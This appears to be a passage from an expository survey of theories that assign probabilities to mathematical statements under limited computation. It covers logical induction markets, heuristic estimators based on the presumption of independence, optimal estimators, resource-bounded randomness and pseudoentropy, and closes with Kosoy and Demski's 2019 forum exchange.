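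Facts that the axioms leave open, such as the colours of ravens, can still have probabilities between 0 and 1, but these are no easier to compute. To construct their probabilities, Hutter and colleagues have to determine which sentences have a suitable interpretation, which no program can always do. They therefore call a reasoning agent based on the theory "fictitious", and they leave approximation as an open problem. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no program can converge to Hutter and colleagues' probabilities.

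### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Hacking's relaxed laws leave open which probabilities to assign. He also wanted to weaken the betting argument, as Eells did later, in the hope that someone who is hard to exploit in practice would reason well. Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea into logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it briefly.

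"Logical Induction" describes a market that gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar each day. A share pays a dollar if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a separate process gradually publishes theorems, for example by publishing on day n all theorems of arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, a trader decides how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell. We then value his shares and cash under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Consistency requires only that the assignment make those theorems true and follow the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. An efficient trader is one who computes his strategy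 for day n in time polynomial in n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, he has risked at most $5. Each share is then worth a dollar, so he gains 50 cents on every share, including those he buys later. After 1,000 days his profit is $500, and it keeps growing, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose a share of the continuum hypothesis costs 20 cents and a share of its negation costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10 under every consistent assignment, because exactly one of the two sentences is true. This constrains the price of the continuum hypothesis, though only relative to other prices, even though nobody can settle a bet on it directly.

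Traders must also change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, no price would be stable for a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so a trader would buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so the trader would sell. If the trader's orders change gradually, there is a price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining the traders into one, adding more each day, and using this fact to find prices at which the combined trader has no good trade.

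They derive many properties from the criterion, including these:

- The price of every sentence settles down. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, and gain 20 cents each time.
- The final prices obey the laws of probability exactly. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that a proof refutes, and strictly in between for sentences that the axioms leave open.
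- The market learns patterns before proofs confirm them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs, and running it on input n takes 2ⁿ days. The price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.
- If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. The algorithm does not meet Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general statement after seeing every instance of it. If a general statement about numbers is true but has no proof, its price always stays below a dollar, even though the price of each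 instance approaches a dollar. They note that no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can meet Gaifman's requirement.

### The cost of withstanding every trader

The traders are limited to polynomial time, but the market needs more. Suppose a program could compute the prices in polynomial time. Let bₙ be 1 if the price of the sentence "bₙ = 1" on day n is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. (Logicians have a standard way to make such circular definitions precise.) A trader can find bₙ by simulating the market. He buys a share of the sentence if bₙ is 1 and sells one if bₙ is 0. Either way, he gains at least 50 cents once the answer is a theorem. If he waits for each bet to pay before making the next, he never risks more than a dollar, and his profits grow without limit. So no polynomial-time market is a logical inductor, provided that its axioms can describe computations.

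Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and can't select which questions to work on. The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast the errors shrink.

An inexploitable estimator runs in polynomial time, even though its opponents can simulate it, because it handles only one problem, fixed in advance. If a program can compute the answers in k¹⁰ steps, an estimator that takes k¹⁰ steps can be perfect. A logical inductor has to assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, so no fixed polynomial running time is enough.

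The two conditions also measure profit differently. An inexploitable estimator limits a test's average profit on questions of each size, whereas a logical inductor limits a trader's total profit over all days. Suppose a test gains 1/k dollars per question at size k. The estimator is still inexploitable if the definition allows errors up to a constant times 1/(k + 1). But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so a trader who could collect 1/k dollars on every day k while risking only a fixed amount would exploit the market.

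A logical inductor needs no probability distribution over questions. It learns from a stream of theorems, and its opponents choose sequences of sentences to bet on. An inexploitable estimator has no such stream, and we judge it on questions drawn at random. However, a logical inductor's price for "7614829 is prime" on any particular day is no better guaranteed than an optimal estimator's answer for that number, because we can change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days and it will still be a logical inductor. The definition fixes only the price's limit, which is 0 for this sentence.

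### Estimates that respond to arguments

Mathematicians often estimate individual quantities without a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, could do the same. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value based on those arguments. A proof checker is similar, but it returns no verdict until someone supplies a valid proof.

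Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how the primality of x affects that of x + 2, we can treat them as independent and multiply, which gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, the first being 10,007 and 10,009, but an excess of this size can easily arise by chance.

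Further arguments change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens 1/3 of the time. Treating the two numbers as independent gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 instead, so we have to multiply the estimate by 3/4. With similar corrections for all larger primes, the estimate ends up about 30% higher than the original.

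A new argument can also overturn the estimate completely. The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probability from such an argument accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that a new argument will overturn it. They don't require the estimates to be calibrated.

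They require six other properties instead:

- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
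- If no argument relates two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

Two of these properties, the ones about irrelevant arguments and independence, are still informal. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six.

They don't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. In the number plate example, ruling out each prime below 271 as a factor of 7614829 moves the estimate further from the truth.

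### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the twenty digits, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty reduce it to the true value, 78. Before the estimator sees the first proof, its forecast of its next estimate should be 90, as with iterated conditioning.

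This requirement concerns the estimator's view of its own output, which creates a loophole. An algorithm could recognise questions about itself and return whatever the principle demands. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an objective version. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where E is the average over a known distribution of expressions Y. Apart from the sign, this is Kosoy and Appel's condition for an inexploitable estimator, with X as the test and with exactly zero in place of an allowed error.

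Exact accuracy can be hard to compute, even when the predictors are few and simple. One of the paper's two case studies is estimating the average product of several correlated quantities that each follow a bell curve. For this problem, the paper proves that finding an accurate linear combination of the predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. It conjectures that every other accurate estimator is also intractable. Approximate accuracy can be achieved efficiently under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open. Kosoy and Appel require only approximate accuracy, but they require it against every efficient test.

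### Judging an estimate by its arguments or by its error

Christiano, Neyman and Xu distinguish heuristic reasoning from experiments. Someone who has counted many twin primes may expect infinitely many because the pattern has held so far. The argument from independence gives a reason why the pattern should continue unless we have overlooked some structure. It also shows where to look for a mistake. A heuristic estimator should be able to combine an argument for a statement with an argument against it. Neyman describes the aim in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) as a general framework for using arguments, rather than algorithms that perform well on particular instances.

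Arguments can also support an estimate for a question that belongs to no obvious family. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a string of bits into a 256-bit string. Does it turn some 256-bit string into 256 zeros? If we treat its outputs as independent and random, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. We can't test this figure by its average error without first deciding which other functions to include in the average.

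Such arguments appear to be common. From a sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, the paper estimates that its authors could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. It warns against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they can't tell how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

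An argument may look sound and still be misleading, as with the primes x and x + 1, so a defender of error minimisation can reply that a record of errors is a way to find out which kinds of argument to trust. The defender can also let each question consist of a statement and an argument about it, drawn together from some distribution. An optimal estimator for these pairs must be at least as accurate, up to an allowed error, as any efficient program, whether that program evaluates the arguments or ignores them. Arguments therefore can't make the estimator's average error noticeably worse, even if they sometimes make a single estimate worse.

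This reply depends on knowing how people choose the arguments. An estimator that is optimal when mathematicians offer whatever they notice may fail when an advocate presents only the arguments for one side. A heuristic estimator is supposed to respond sensibly to any set of arguments, which is a more ambitious goal. But nobody has found one that meets even the six basic requirements, so for now no general rule for judging arguments can replace a record of errors.

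### The theories side by side

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that probabilities for all sentences of a logic would have much wider uses than most of their own examples. They object that the existing constructions are either much further from realistic algorithms than their own or have properties that give much weaker grounds for calling the numbers probabilities. Their own estimators for arbitrary problems are also far from realistic algorithms when the advice is uncomputable.

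| Theory | What receives a probability | Laws that hold exactly | Computation | What makes the numbers good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman's theory, as extended by Hutter and colleagues | Every sentence of a logic | All | No program can converge to the probabilities of Hutter and colleagues | Coherence, and learning general statements from instances |
| Hacking's proposal | Any statement | Those that depend on implications the reasoner has proved | Depends on the reasoner | Agreement with known proofs |
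| Logical inductors | Every sentence of a logic | All, but only in the limit | More than polynomial time | No efficient trader can make unlimited profits |
| Heuristic estimators | Single statements and quantities | Addition, and bounds with a supplied proof | Efficient, but no known algorithm meets all the requirements | The arguments behind them |
| Optimal estimators | Questions from a family with a known distribution | A few, such as staying between 0 and 1 after cutting off | Polynomial time, sometimes with advice | Low average squared error |

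### Randomness and information for limited observers

Other theories measure how random or informative something appears to an observer with limited time, but don't estimate the answer to each question. Kosoy and Appel mention two such theories as related to theirs.

Jack Lutz developed a theory of which infinite sequences of bits look random to an efficient observer. It uses betting strategies called martingales, in which a gambler starts with a dollar and bets on each bit in turn, at odds that are fair for a chosen random process such as tossing a coin. For example, if the n-th bit is 1 when n is prime and 0 otherwise, a gambler who tests each number can stake all his money every time and double it with each bit, so the sequence doesn't look like coin tosses to him. A sequence looks random to efficient observers if no efficient gambler can win without limit, even if a slow program can produce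 every bit.

As with a logical inductor, no efficient bettor with a limited amount to lose can win an unlimited amount against such a sequence. But the odds in Lutz's theory come from a fixed random process, while a logical inductor adjusts its prices as it learns. Lutz's gambler also sees all earlier bits before betting on the next one, whereas a test of an optimal estimator receives one random question and no earlier answers. Kosoy and Appel suspect that Lutz's theory is closely related to theirs, but leave the formal comparison to future work.

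The other related concept is pseudoentropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A random process has a pseudoentropy of at least h bits if no efficient test can distinguish its output from that of some process with an entropy of h bits. For example, if a pseudorandom generator stretches 100 random bits to 200, its output has an entropy of at most 100 bits. But no efficient test can distinguish that output from 200 fair coin tosses, so its pseudoentropy is 200 bits. Boaz Barak, Ronen Shaltiel and Avi Wigderson studied several definitions of this kind in 2003.

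We can use optimal estimates to calculate pseudoentropy in the example of quadratic residues. For a reasoner with unlimited time who knows N and x, the answer has no entropy. An efficient reasoner is certain of the answer when the Jacobi symbol is −1 and gives each answer probability 1/2 when it is +1. The two symbols are equally likely, so the answer has an average pseudoentropy of half a bit under the quadratic residuosity assumption. Someone who knows only that a quarter of the numbers are quadratic residues has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so computing the symbol removes about 0.31 bits. Pseudoentropy summarises how much uncertainty remains, while the optimal estimates also show which questions are uncertain.

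Kosoy and Appel also cite Zheng's work on prediction markets whose traders use polynomial-size circuits. These markets minimise a proper scoring rule under a limit on computation, much as optimal estimators do. According to Kosoy and Appel, Zheng relates the markets to pseudoentropy but doesn't develop the idea further.

### Kosoy's exchange with Demski

In 2019 Kosoy discussed the purpose of such theories on a forum with Abram Demski, who helped prove that no program can converge to the probabilities of Hutter and colleagues. Demski wanted to model what people seem to do without difficulty, such as guessing how likely a sentence of arithmetic is to be true. He admitted that attempts to do this easily lead to infeasible algorithms, such as logical induction, but still found these algorithms useful as a standard for doing the task well. Since people can't be using such an algorithm, something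 about human reasoning remains to be explained.

Kosoy preferred to start from the conditions an algorithm should satisfy rather than from its inner workings. She thought we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, though we can only speculate about how one works. She often used a bound on regret as the condition, where regret is the difference between what an agent could have achieved with the best strategy and what it did achieve. She could explain how good predictions help an agent achieve more, but she wasn't convinced that logic helps. An agent can run any program only for a short time, and she doubted that proving theorems about longer runs would have any practical benefit that a simpler method couldn't provide.

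Demski answered that he was also looking for conditions, but was less sure which kind of regret mattered. He said logical induction had helped him understand how mathematicians form conjectures, whether or not it improved any bound. He did not expect an agent to prove theorems about programs that run too long, but thought it could learn to estimate their results by practising on programs that finish.

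Kosoy agreed that this last idea had merit, and sketched what she called a "rather half-baked" way to use it without formal logic. Her agent can ask a computer to run any program for a limited time. Suppose the agent learns from a few observations that part of its environment behaves like a short but slow program. A longer program would give the same results much faster, but discovering it from the environment alone would take a great many observations. The agent can instead use its spare time to learn that the two programs agree, and then use the faster one when it has to act.
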